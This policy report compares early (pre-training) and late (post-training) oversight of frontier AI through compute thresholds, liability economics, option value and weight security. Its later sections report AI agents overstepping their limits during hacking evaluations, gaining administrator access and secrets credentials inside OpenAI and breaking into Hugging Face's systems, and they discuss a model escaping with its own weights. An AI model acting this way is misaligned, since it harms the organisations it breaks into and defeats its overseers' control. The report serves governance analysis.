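# Overseeing frontier AI before training or after: compute-stage and deployment-stage intervention compared

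## The stages of a frontier model and what counts as early or late oversight

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models by running tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. Governments now worry about what the models can do. A model that finds software flaws for the people who maintain the software can also find them for attackers, and one that helps a biologist may also help a terrorist.

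A government that wants to reduce such dangers can act before a model exists or once it does. Compute-stage oversight means duties or limits that apply before or during training, when people know little about the model beyond how much computation the developer plans to use. Deployment-stage oversight means duties or limits that apply to a model that already exists, when people can test what it does but can also steal it, misuse it or publish it.

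Both early and late oversight are in use. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to report a model once they know it will exceed a set amount of computation, which they may know before training starts. In the United States, President Trump signed an order on June 2, 2026 that asks companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to thirty days before public release, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre.

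People who describe oversight as "early" or "late" often have different events in mind. Following an imagined model from the first chip order to the day anyone can download it shows where the confusion comes from.

### Chips, and a number on paper

Suppose a company wants to train a model with 500 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. It first needs hardware, say 20,000 chips, which it buys or rents from a cloud company for about five months. At this point there is a building, a contract, some code and a plan, but no model to steal.

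Outsiders can learn a fair amount about the data centre. The research group Epoch AI tracks the largest ones, and its *AI scaling* pages estimate that the single-site record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But outsiders can't tell what a big data centre is for, because the same chips can train a new model or answer the users of an old one. For a popular model, answering users can take far more computation in total than training did. The cloud company knows more because it sees how many chips its customer runs and for how long. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that it could confirm a developer's figures without looking at the code or the data. Stopping the project at this stage would cost the company little, because the chips can go to other work.

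The plan already includes the number that regulators focus on, training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. It is easily confused with "FLOP per second", which measures speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100 chip that performs 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week.

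A standard estimate needs only two facts about the plan:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments into which developers cut text. The six comes from the way a network learns. Running a token forward through the network costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to find out how each parameter should change costs about four more. "Active" matters because many recent models send each token through only part of the network, and the idle parameters cost nothing. With 500 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens:

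C = 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 10^26 FLOP

Calculating from the hardware gives the same figure. If each of the 20,000 chips delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the cluster delivers 8 × 10^18, and 10^26 operations take 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days. This assumes that the company gets about 40% of an Nvidia H100's theoretical peak of 989 trillion operations a second, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

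The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include both routes, and their worked examples show that a limit on training compute is not a limit on model size. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. One with only 600 million parameters took nearly twice as much, 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

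Companies need an accurate estimate of this number for their own purposes before they commit money to a training run. The imagined run uses about 70 million chip-hours. At $1.80 an hour for an H100, a price that Heim and Koessler call rather optimistic, it would cost about $125 million, excluding salaries and earlier experiments.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty begins. The AI Act sets it at 10^25 FLOP. The Commission expects developers to estimate their total before the main training run starts, and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate is above the threshold. It tolerates an error of 30%. That tolerance hardly matters for the imagined model, because the plan exceeds the threshold tenfold and the cluster would cross it after about fifteen days. It matters a good deal near the threshold, where a developer who expects 8 × 10^24 FLOP could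 end up slightly above 10^25 and still be within the tolerance.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Training then begins with pretraining, in which the network goes through its 33 trillion tokens, predicting each from the ones before it, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters slightly after each batch to reduce the errors. The final parameter values are the weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

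When training starts, the weights are random numbers with no value. By the end, they hold most of what the model has learned. The developer regularly saves copies during training in case of a crash, and each copy is a somewhat better model than the last, so the model becomes usable gradually. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 500 billion parameters takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Late in training, a thief could therefore get a capable model by copying a file, without needing the data centre that trained it.

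Outsiders see almost nothing of a pretraining run. The cloud company can tell that its chips are in use, and a regulator knows what the developer has reported. The cloud company, or a government with the power to do so, could still halt the run, but if it is halted late, the last saved copy of the model remains.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, such as operating a computer or writing a program that must pass certain tests. A scoring procedure rewards successful attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the rewarded behavior more likely. This stage was once a minor final step but is now a large part of how models improve. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, the best models improved almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, and the change roughly coincides with the laboratories' turn to reinforcement learning.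 Yet *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that nearly every major frontier law, in force or in draft, rests on the belief that progress comes mainly from bigger pretraining runs.

The remaining dispute is over what the compute figure should include. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, for three reasons. Scaling laws, the measured regularities that link compute to a model's prediction errors, describe pretraining. Later tuning usually added only about 1% to the compute used, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Developers also tune the same model repeatedly, so including tuning would require a new calculation each time. They concede that techniques applied after pretraining can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would.

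The Commission's rule of thumb is broader and counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including reinforcement learning. If a developer generates 100 artificial training examples with a private model and keeps the best ten, the compute behind all 100 counts. Compute for safety tests does not count, nor does compute for experiments that only informed the staff. A developer may also leave out the compute used to train a "parent" model whose outputs it used to teach a smaller one, which is a fairly large exclusion. The broader count will produce more arguments about what belongs in the total, but it still looks like the better choice because the 1% figure dates from 2024 and so much work now happens after pretraining.

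Developers can also interrupt training at this stage. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that after incidents during tests, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August 2026 and Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. Such a pause delays the next version of the weights but does not change versions the company has already saved.

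### Testing, internal use and release

Once a model is finished or nearly finished, the developer can run capability evaluations, which test what the model can do, especially in dangerous fields such as cyberattack or biology. For the first time, the model's abilities can be measured instead of forecast. The weights are normally still on machines the developer owns or rents, and outsiders learn the results only if the developer shares them or invites outsiders to take part. In practice, testing overlaps with training because developers test copies of the model saved along the way.

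Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model in its own work before or without public release, often starts around the same time. Engineers let the model write code, and researchers let it run experiments. Public release may follow months later or not at all. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, Anthropic unveiled a model named Mythos in spring 2026 but declined to release it publicly, saying it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities.

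Anthropic chose to announce that model. Another company might have kept quiet, and the public would have had little way to find out. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, has called the companies' voluntary reports insufficient and asked for mandatory incident reporting and more visibility into internal deployments. Stopping a model is still easy at this stage, because the company can cut off staff access or delete every copy, as long as nobody has stolen the weights.

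The next stage is release, where much depends on the form it takes. Users reach a hosted model through the developer's or a cloud company's servers, without receiving the weights. Thousands of outsiders can now probe the model's behaviour, though they cannot look inside it. The developer can still take the model offline, but this does not recall answers that users already have. Anthropic took its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 to comply with a US government directive, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

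An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Publishing the imagined model means uploading that one terabyte. Outsiders can then study the model as closely as its makers can, alter it, remove its safeguards and run it without monitoring. Even if a website takes down the file, no one can recall the copies already downloaded.

Models do not always go through these stages in order. Many hosted models never become open-weight, and some models are released for download without being hosted first. A theft during internal deployment would give outsiders the weights before any release. One model can also be at two stages at once. For example, the Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5.

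As a frontier model moves through these stages, outsiders can usually learn more about it, but anyone's ability to stop it tends to shrink. Control drops when usable weights first exist, because a copy could then get out, and it drops much further if one does. Before that happens, a developer who moves from internal use to hosted release gives up comparatively little control.

### Before and after what?

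Lawyers and economists call early intervention ex ante and late intervention ex post. Ex ante rules try to prevent harm, while ex post rules apply after it has happened, through compensation or punishment. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) draws the same contrast between regulation, which may prevent harms, and litigation, which compensates for them.

But the same paper quotes the legal scholar Matthew Scherer, who contrasted the difficulty of limiting harm from AI systems "once they have been developed" with the possibility of directing "AI development ex ante". Scherer defines early and late relative to development, which might come years before the harm.

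In the case of the imagined model, pretraining ends in May, a government laboratory tests the model in September, the company releases it in October, and a criminal uses it to break into a hospital's computers in December. The September test is ex ante by the usual definition because it comes before the harm. It also comes before release, but well after training. For anyone mainly worried about theft, that delay matters because the weights could have been stolen at any time since May. Two people who both demand action "before it is too late" can therefore be asking for measures six months or more apart.

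This report uses "ex ante" and "ex post" in their usual sense, to mean before and after harm occurs. It separates compute-stage from deployment-stage oversight at a different point, when usable weights are created. From then on, people can test what the model does, and they can also steal, misuse or publish it. Release would be a poorer dividing line because all of this is already possible before release.

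Under this convention, "deployment-stage" is a loose name, because it covers a test in a sealed laboratory months before deployment. The line between the stages is also not sharp, since weights become usable gradually. Reinforcement learning is hard to classify because training is still under way but a usable model already exists. It is sensible to apply the line to each version of the weights separately. An order that stops further training is then compute-stage oversight of the version that does not yet exist, while an order to lock up or test the version on disk is deployment-stage oversight.

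Under EU law, the European Commission treats these stages as parts of a single lifecycle, which begins with the large pretraining run and includes everything the developer later does to the model. Duties to assess risks and guard against theft apply throughout. Many duties under the AI Act fall on whoever places a model "on the market". According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, that can include purely internal use, even if no customer has used the model directly, when the use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the Union.

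### Timing, trigger and instrument

Even with a fixed line between early and late oversight, people who debate the two tend to conflate three questions: when the regulator acts, what triggers the action, and what the action is.

Heim and Koessler list five things a policymaker has to settle: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric to use to identify those models, where to set the threshold, and what to require of models above it. The metric and threshold together make up the trigger, and the requirement is the instrument. They don't list timing separately, but include it in their case for compute as a metric, since a developer can estimate compute before training.

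A trigger can be an input, such as compute or money, or a measured property of the model, such as its score on a test of hacking skill. It can also be an event, such as a release or an accident. Another option is to base the trigger on something other than models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favors regulating frontier companies as companies, including the models they use only internally, arguing that any definition of a frontier model quickly goes out of date.

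The instruments range from mild to severe. A notice duty only requires the developer to give the government certain information. A condition allows the work if the developer takes certain precautions. A licence requirement forbids the work until an official approves it, and a ban forbids it outright. Withdrawal takes a released model out of use, and damages require the developer to compensate anyone it has harmed.

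A rule triggered by training compute can still act late, although people often treat compute thresholds as the mark of early regulation. The AI Act uses a compute threshold to trigger duties that mostly apply after training, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked on returning to office, required companies to report planned training above 10^26 FLOP and the results of adversarial tests on the finished model. Tests of one model can also trigger oversight of the next before its weights exist. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* mentions proposals for "evaluation-gated scaling", under which test results from an existing model determine whether the developer may train a larger one.

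Regulators can use different instruments at the same stage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a path on which companies first notify the government of planned frontier training runs, later have to submit a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe, as the builders of nuclear power plants do, and eventually need approval. The timing and trigger are the same for all three requirements, but a government that can veto a run has far more power than one that is only notified of it. Someone who opposes "pre-training regulation" might object only to the veto.

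Licensing can come after the fact, though most people would expect it beforehand. Just Security pointed out that the US order of June 2026 created no compulsory licence. When the government then forced Anthropic's models offline, a commentary in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an arbitrary, "post-hoc" licensing system.

Four cases that cause trouble for a simple early/late division look like this on the three questions:

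| Case | When the regulator acts | What triggers action | What the action is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to announce a planned training run | Before usable weights exist | An input: planned compute above a threshold | Notice |
| Government testing before release | After training, before release and usually before harm | An approaching release; compute or tested ability may decide which models qualify | A condition of release if compulsory, a request if voluntary |
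| Order to withdraw a released model | After release, before or after harm | A property that officials have found in the model or suspect, or harm already done | Withdrawal |
| Harm done by a model still inside the company | After harm, before release | The harm itself | Damages; possibly a duty to report, or an order to stop using the model |

Only the duty to announce a planned training run is compute-stage oversight. Testing before release is both ex ante and deployment-stage, so advocates of early action and of late action can both recommend it, sometimes without noticing that they agree.

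An order to withdraw a model can cover internal deployment as well as public release. *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026) reported that the American directive of June 2026 barred every foreign national from the two models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Harm from a model still inside the company is the hardest case to call early or late, because it happens after training but before release. In July 2026, OpenAI models awaiting release broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). A statute whose duties start when a model has usable weights would have applied to those models that day, while one whose duties start at public release would not have.

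## The economics of preventing harm by rule or penalising it afterwards

A government that wants to prevent break-ins like the one at Hugging Face can order AI companies to take particular precautions, such as testing models only on machines with no internet connection. Or it can make the companies pay for whatever harm they do and let them work out which precautions are worth the money. Economists usually call the first approach regulation and the second liability, a duty to compensate victims that courts enforce. They have compared the two since the 1970s, mostly for cars, factories and waste dumps.

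The case for liability is that a company that has to pay for all the harm it causes will spend another dollar on safety whenever that dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected harm, and no official has to know which precautions work. Gabriel Weil made this case for frontier AI in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). The models create risks for outsiders, and liability puts the cost back on the developer. Weil was answering Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who had argued in Lawfare's *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that a government forced to choose should probably prefer regulation. Both sides accept that liability can make developers more careful, but they disagree about how much. The older theory of liability largely sets out the conditions under which it has this effect.

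### Inputs and outputs

In *Prior Regulation versus Post Liability* (1977), Donald Wittman treated the choice as one between monitoring an activity's inputs and monitoring its outputs. Speed is an input to driving, and a crash is an output. A government can fine drivers who speed, whether or not they crash, or it can ignore speed and make drivers pay for the crashes they cause.

Making drivers pay for crashes leaves each one free to choose the least burdensome way to be safe, such as fitting better brakes or staying at home in fog. Courts also need to examine only the drivers who crash. A speed limit makes more sense if police can observe speed cheaply, speed reliably predicts crashes, and money can't make up for the damage. Citing Wittman, *The Rationale for Regulation* (Marcus and Bromiley, 1988) favours direct controls for losses that are irreversible or hard for courts to measure, provided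 that limiting the dangerous activity doesn't cost too much.

In these terms, training compute is an input, and a power cut that a hacker causes with a model's help is an output. A model's score on a hacking test lies between the two, because it is closer to the harm than compute is but officials can obtain it before the harm occurs. Compute is easy to observe, but it predicts danger much less reliably than speed predicts crashes, partly because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less compute.

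Penalties on outputs work only if managers notice them. Marcus and Bromiley looked for such a penalty in carmakers' share prices after recalls. The American road-safety agency was involved in recalling more than 82 million American-made vehicles between 1966 and 1982. An earlier study had found that a major recall cut a carmaker's stock-market value by nearly seven times the recall's direct cost, a loss that should get any manager's attention. Marcus and Bromiley found a similar drop over the first two days, but hardly any trace of it after ten. Most of the effect came from Chrysler, which was at risk of bankruptcy at the time. This is weak evidence about AI liability because it concerns share prices rather than court judgments, but a penalty can still be large on average and too noisy for managers to learn from.

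### Shavell's four determinants

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal version 1984), Shavell argued that the choice between liability and regulation depends on four factors: whether the company or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm it might do, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. Shavell concluded that existing law is broadly sensible by this standard, with courts dealing with most ordinary accidents and agencies constraining activities that seriously threaten health or the environment.

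A regulator who knows less than the company will demand too much care in some places and too little in others, whereas a company that expects to pay for harm can act on what it knows. By this reasoning, a frontier developer is a good candidate for liability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that developers have more information about their models, get it earlier, and would find some of it hard to convey even if they had a duty to share it. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) describes an enormous gap in expertise between developers and almost everyone else, including regulators, courts and academic experts. Governments also learn more over time, which *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation* identifies as the main reason earlier commentators preferred incentives that come after the event.

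But even a developer that knows more than a regulator may not know enough. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that the possible harms of AI are so hard to foresee that liability is unlikely to make developers take proper account of them. Liability also gives companies a reason not to investigate risks, because an internal memo warning that a model could help someone make a biological weapon would be useful to a future victim's lawyers as well as to the safety team. Ramakrishnan finds this especially disturbing because society relies on the same companies to discover the risks.

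So this determinant favours liability for harms that developers understand, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, and a rule that makes developers investigate poorly understood catastrophic risks and share what they find.

**Ability to pay.** Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion, including its future profits, and its models have a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of doing $1 trillion of damage. A precaution that costs $100 million a year would halve that chance, saving the public $500 million a year in expected harm, so the company ought to take it. But the company can't lose more than the $50 billion it is worth. To its owners, the precaution is worth only $25 million a year, so they will turn it down if they consider only the money.

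Economists call such a company judgment-proof. The problem gets worse if the owners expect the company to fail unless it releases a model before its rivals, because they then have less to lose in court. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) lists the judgment-proof problem, the race between companies and slow regulation as major reasons why frontier developers underinvest in safety.

This determinant strongly favours rules, but only for harms that could bankrupt the developer. If the damage were $1 billion, the same developer could pay in full, and liability would give it the right incentive.

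**The chance of a suit.** Victims may not know who harmed them, or each may have lost too little to bother suing. A criminal who writes an attack with a model's help has no reason to mention the model, and if the model was open-weight and ran on the criminal's own computer, no company has a record of the session. If victims could trace only half of such attacks to the developer, the precaution in the example would be worth $12.5 million a year to the developer's owners instead of $25 million. As Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out, no one could sue over human extinction, and a lesser catastrophe might leave no working courts.

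People do sue over harms they can see and trace. Ramakrishnan, for example, discusses several suits against OpenAI over suicides that its chatbot allegedly encouraged. The chance of a suit, like ability to pay, therefore favours rules for the largest harms and for harms that are hard to trace, and liability for most other harms.

**Administrative cost.** Liability uses the courts only when an accident happens, whereas rules require a government to pay inspectors every year. This favours liability for activities that are common and mostly harmless, such as cutting down trees in private gardens. *Safety cases for frontier AI* observes that the high cost of training frontier models leaves only a handful of companies to supervise. One agency could do that at a modest cost compared with what those companies spend. For now this favours rules, at least mildly, but it would favour them less if cheaper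 training let hundreds of companies build dangerous models.

### Using rules and liability together

Governments often use both. American law requires drug companies to test a new medicine before they sell it, and also lets patients sue if it harms them. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, explains this combination by the weaknesses of each method. The regulator doesn't know how dangerous each company is and has to set one standard for all of them. Liability reflects the actual harm, but some companies can't pay and others are never sued. When the two are combined, a modest common standard makes every company take some precautions, and the threat of a lawsuit makes the more dangerous ones take more.

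Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, a working paper that the *American Economic Review* published in 1990, found a reason to combine the two even when every company can pay and every victim sues. They studied negligence, the form of liability in which a company pays only if a court decides that it took too little care. When the company chooses its precautions, it has to guess where the court will set the standard. It therefore minimises

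C(x) + R(x)A(x)

where x is the level of precaution, C(x) is its cost, A(x) is the expected harm, and R(x) is the chance that a court will later judge x to be too low. Society would want the company to minimise C(x) + A(x).

Because the factor R(x) is less than one, the company ignores part of the harm and takes less care than it should. But extra care also lowers R(x), and so the chance of having to pay anything, which can make the company too careful. The company takes too little care when the standard is very uncertain, because a little more care barely changes the odds in court. It takes too much when the standard is nearly certain, because a little more care almost guarantees that it will win. Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering, then new, as an example of great uncertainty, and car accidents as an example of little.

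Some invented numbers show how a rule helps. Suppose that expected harm is $4 million if the company spends $10 million on precautions, and that each further million cuts the harm by about 22%. The ideal spending is $10 million, where one more dollar of precaution prevents one dollar of harm. If the company thinks the court's standard is equally likely to fall anywhere between $2 million and $18 million, its cheapest choice is to spend about $9.1 million. If it can narrow that range to between $8 million and $12 million, it will spend about $10.9 million.

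Suppose that, in the more uncertain case, a regulator requires every company to spend at least $6 million. The company already planned to spend more than that, but the rule still affects its choice because it now knows that no court will set the standard below $6 million. Its chance of falling short goes up, so its cheapest choice rises to $10 million, the ideal amount. A legal minimum of $10 million would have made it spend about $11.2 million.

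In general, when courts also enforce liability, the best rule demands less than the ideal amount of care, a conclusion Kolstad and colleagues called startling. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) later showed that the argument needs one further, mild assumption. There are two exceptions. First, a rule does harm if companies are already too careful, so a developer whose chatbot refuses harmless medical questions for fear of lawsuits doesn't need a stricter rule on medical questions. Second, if no suit could ever succeed, liability adds nothing and the rule has to demand the ideal amount of care. Kolstad and colleagues say this might happen with harms so new that their consequences are unclear "but suspected of being catastrophic".

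That describes the worst risks of frontier AI quite well. The model therefore supports strict rules against catastrophe and more modest ones against everyday harms, which courts can partly deter by penalising them afterwards.

In *Risk-Sharing in the Design of Environmental Policy*, Segerson (1986) distinguishes actions that a regulator can observe from those it can't. An inspector can check the design of a landfill, but not how carefully the staff handle waste every day. Segerson shows that if a government can regulate the observable actions, liability alone is never better than regulation and liability together. If unobservable care also affects the risk, regulation alone is not the best policy either. She therefore objected to proposals to exempt companies from all liability if they complied with regulations, although she saw a case for limiting their liability when they are averse to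 risk.

Regulators can observe some of an AI developer's actions, such as how much compute it plans to use, where it stores its weights and whether it ran a required test. It is much harder to observe whether an engineer stopped to investigate a strange test result. A rule can cover the observable actions, but careful daily work depends more on what the company stands to lose if something goes wrong.

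### Steps that no one can undo

None of this settles whether a government should step in before training. A veto on a training run and a test of the finished model both come before the harm, so Shavell's determinants favour them equally. The difference is that by the time of the test, usable weights exist and someone can copy them.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed decisions of this kind in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered an area of wild land that someone wants to develop. Suppose that building on it now would bring in 11. Leaving it wild will turn out to be worth either 20 or nothing, with equal chances, which makes 10 on average. Building looks slightly better. But an owner who waits a year will find out what the wild land is worth. If it is worth 20, she keeps it. If it is worth nothing, she builds and earns 10, having lost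 a year's income. On average, waiting brings her

0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15

which beats building at once by 4. The irreversible choice has a hidden cost, because it destroys the owner's chance to act on what she learns later. Economists call the value of keeping that chance an option value.

Publishing a model's weights is much like building on the land. Waiting a few months has drawbacks, but it lets the developer test the model, or offer it as a hosted model and watch how people use it. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can keep the weights private.

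The option argument is weaker for training than for land. The landowner learns the land's value by waiting, whether or not she builds, but people can learn much of what they want to know about a new model only by training it. A government that blocks a run until it knows more may therefore have to wait a long time, though it would still learn something as other models appear and researchers improve their tests.

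Training is also easier to undo than building, as long as the weights stay inside the company. A securely stored model therefore gives people new information and leaves open whether to release it. If a thief or the model itself can get the weights out, training may permanently remove that choice. Whether option value counts for or against a training run depends in large part on how good the developer's security is.

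David Collingridge described a similar problem for whole technologies in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of an early twentieth-century British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

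People often cite this problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, as a reason to regulate early, but the royal commission looked at cars early and worried about the wrong thing. Collingridge himself advised preferring technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct once discovered. By that standard a hosted model is much better than an open-weight one, although it may become harder to withdraw over time. Switching off a model that hospitals rely on takes little technical effort, but few governments would want to order it.

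### Blocking a run or testing the model later

A simple inequality brings escape, testing and lost benefits together. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate of real risks. Suppose that a regulator can either block a training run, which brings no harm and no benefit, or let it go ahead and test the finished model, allowing release only if the model passes. The result depends on seven quantities:

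- p is the chance that the run yields a dangerous model.
- L is the loss if a dangerous model escapes or is released.
- q is the chance that a dangerous model escapes before the test, through theft or otherwise.
- m is the test's false-negative rate, the share of dangerous models that it lets through.
- f is its false-positive rate, the share of harmless models that it stops.
- B is the benefit of releasing a harmless model.
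- t is the cost of testing.

A dangerous model can do harm in two ways. It can escape before the test, with chance q. Or it can stay where it is, with chance 1 − q, and then pass the test by mistake, with chance m. The expected loss from letting the run go ahead is therefore pL[q + (1 − q)m], plus the cost of the test. The expected benefit is B multiplied by the chance that the model is harmless, 1 − p, and by the chance that a harmless model passes, 1 − f. Blocking the run is better when

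pL[q + (1 − q)m] + t > (1 − p)(1 − f)B

Let p = 0.02, L = 1000, B = 10, m = 0.2, f = 0.1 and t = 0. One run in fifty then produces a dangerous model, which would do a hundred times as much harm as a harmless model does good. The right-hand side is 0.98 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.82, and the left-hand side depends on the chance of escape.

If q is 0.05, the left-hand side is 20 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 4.8, so the regulator should let the run go ahead and test the model later. If q is 0.4, the left-hand side is 20 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 10.4, so the regulator should block the run. The two sides are equal when q is about 0.30. The two cases differ only in the security around the weights.

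A better test can't fully make up for bad security. Even if the test never missed a dangerous model, blocking would be better whenever q was above about 0.44. Likewise, even with perfect security, blocking would be better if the test missed more than about 44% of dangerous models.

The regulator's third choice is to let the run go ahead on condition that the developer secures the weights first. Suppose this duty cuts q from 0.4 to 0.05.

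| Policy | Expected loss | Expected benefit | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the run with weak security, test later | 10.4 | 8.82 | −1.58 |
| Block the run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Require strong security before training, test later | 4.8 | 8.82 | 4.02 |

The security duty reduces the expected loss by 5.6 without blocking anything. It is the best of the three policies if the security costs less than 4.02. The duty is compute-stage oversight because it must apply before there are weights to steal, but its main effect is to make it worthwhile to wait for the later test.

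### Rivals, sunk costs and disagreement

The inequality assumes that nobody trains the model if the regulator blocks the run. But a rival might train a similar one, perhaps in another country and with worse security. When q was 0.4, blocking looked right by a margin of 1.58. Suppose blocking might lead a rival to train an equivalent model that it would not otherwise have built, with a 0.7 chance of escape and everything else the same. The rival's run would have a net result of 8.82 − 15.2 = −6.38, so blocking does more harm than good if the chance of the rival stepping in is more than about one in four. This effect doesn't arise if the rival would have trained its model anyway, so the argument depends on how much training a block displaces and how much it prevents.

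The inequality also leaves out the cost of training. If the run costs 3 on the same scale, the net benefit of allowing it falls from 8.82 to 5.82, and the break-even chance of escape drops from about 0.30 to about 0.11. Once the developer has spent the money, stopping the model won't recover it. A regulator could therefore be right to block a run in January but, if the run goes ahead anyway, to allow the model's release in September, even if nobody's estimate of the danger has changed. The developer will also fight harder against a ban in September, when it has a finished product to sell. The inequality also omits a benefit that favours allowing the run, which is what people learn from training a model, even one they never release.

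Disagreement about p and L is harder to deal with. With q at 0.05, the regulator should test later if p is below about 3.6% and block the run if it is above. With q at 0.4, the threshold falls to about 1.7%. Someone who puts p at 1% will want to test later at either value of q, while someone who puts it at 5% will want to block the run, so better security will not settle their disagreement. Disagreement about L has the same effect, because the expected loss depends on the product of p and L.

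LawAI counts this in favour of liability. An approval system needs officials to decide in advance which risks are acceptable, while a court can wait to see what harm occurs. Two people who disagree about p can still agree that a developer should pay for the damage it does. That agreement helps much less if the damage exceeds what the developer could ever pay.

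## What can go wrong between training and release

The case for intervening before training depends on what can happen between the end of training and release, when only the developer has the model. If a model could do no harm during that time, a government would have little reason to act earlier. It could let every run go ahead, test the resulting models and stop the dangerous ones. In the illustration with invented numbers, whether the regulator should block the run depended on the chance that a dangerous model would escape before release.

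Much of the evidence dates from 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have described how their own models got into other organisations' computers during tests, and an outside evaluator spent eleven weeks at Anthropic measuring how much AI speeds up its research. The evidence on theft is thinner because companies seldom disclose it.

### A file worth stealing

The hypothetical 500-billion-parameter model cost about $125 million in chip time. Someone who copies its one-terabyte file avoids that cost, along with the earlier spending on salaries and failed experiments. The copy is also more useful for crime than a customer account, because the thief can train away the model's refusals and nobody monitors how it is used.

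A thief still needs hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so sixteen of them can hold the weights with some memory to spare. At $1.80 an hour each, they cost about $29 an hour. The thief also needs software that fits the model's design and a few engineers who know how to run it. These requirements would stop a vandal, but not a large criminal group, and certainly not a state.

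Sixteen chips can't serve millions of customers, and the stolen model falls behind as the developer trains better ones. Theft is therefore most worrying where a few copies are enough, as they might be for finding flaws in a hospital's software. A state with its own data centres could do more, including training the model further.

Weights can also leak without any hacking. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone had posted the weights on a public forum. Those models weren't especially dangerous, but Meta could not get them back.

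The usual scale for judging defences against theft comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. They identified 38 ways to attack a developer and defined five security levels according to the strongest attacker each should probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
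| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A crime syndicate or a malicious employee | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

Even the $10 million operation is cheap for a model that cost $125 million to train. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues thought the fifth level was out of reach and that developers would probably need help from national-security agencies to achieve it.

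When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced stronger protection for the model's weights. The protection was aimed mainly at capable attackers who don't work for a state, and Anthropic did not claim it would stop a determined state. One measure limited how fast data could leave Anthropic's servers, which slows theft because the weights are a large file. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to copy at a gigabit a second but more than nine days at ten megabits a second, which leaves more time for someone to notice.

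In July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) unexpectedly gained administrator control over part of its cloud research infrastructure during tests of hacking ability. They also got credentials for the service that manages its secrets, according to OpenAI's technical report. After discovering this, the company locked down the weights of the model family mainly responsible, but six days later it found another saved version still in use. It then moved the saved versions into restricted storage and removed the copies from their original research locations.

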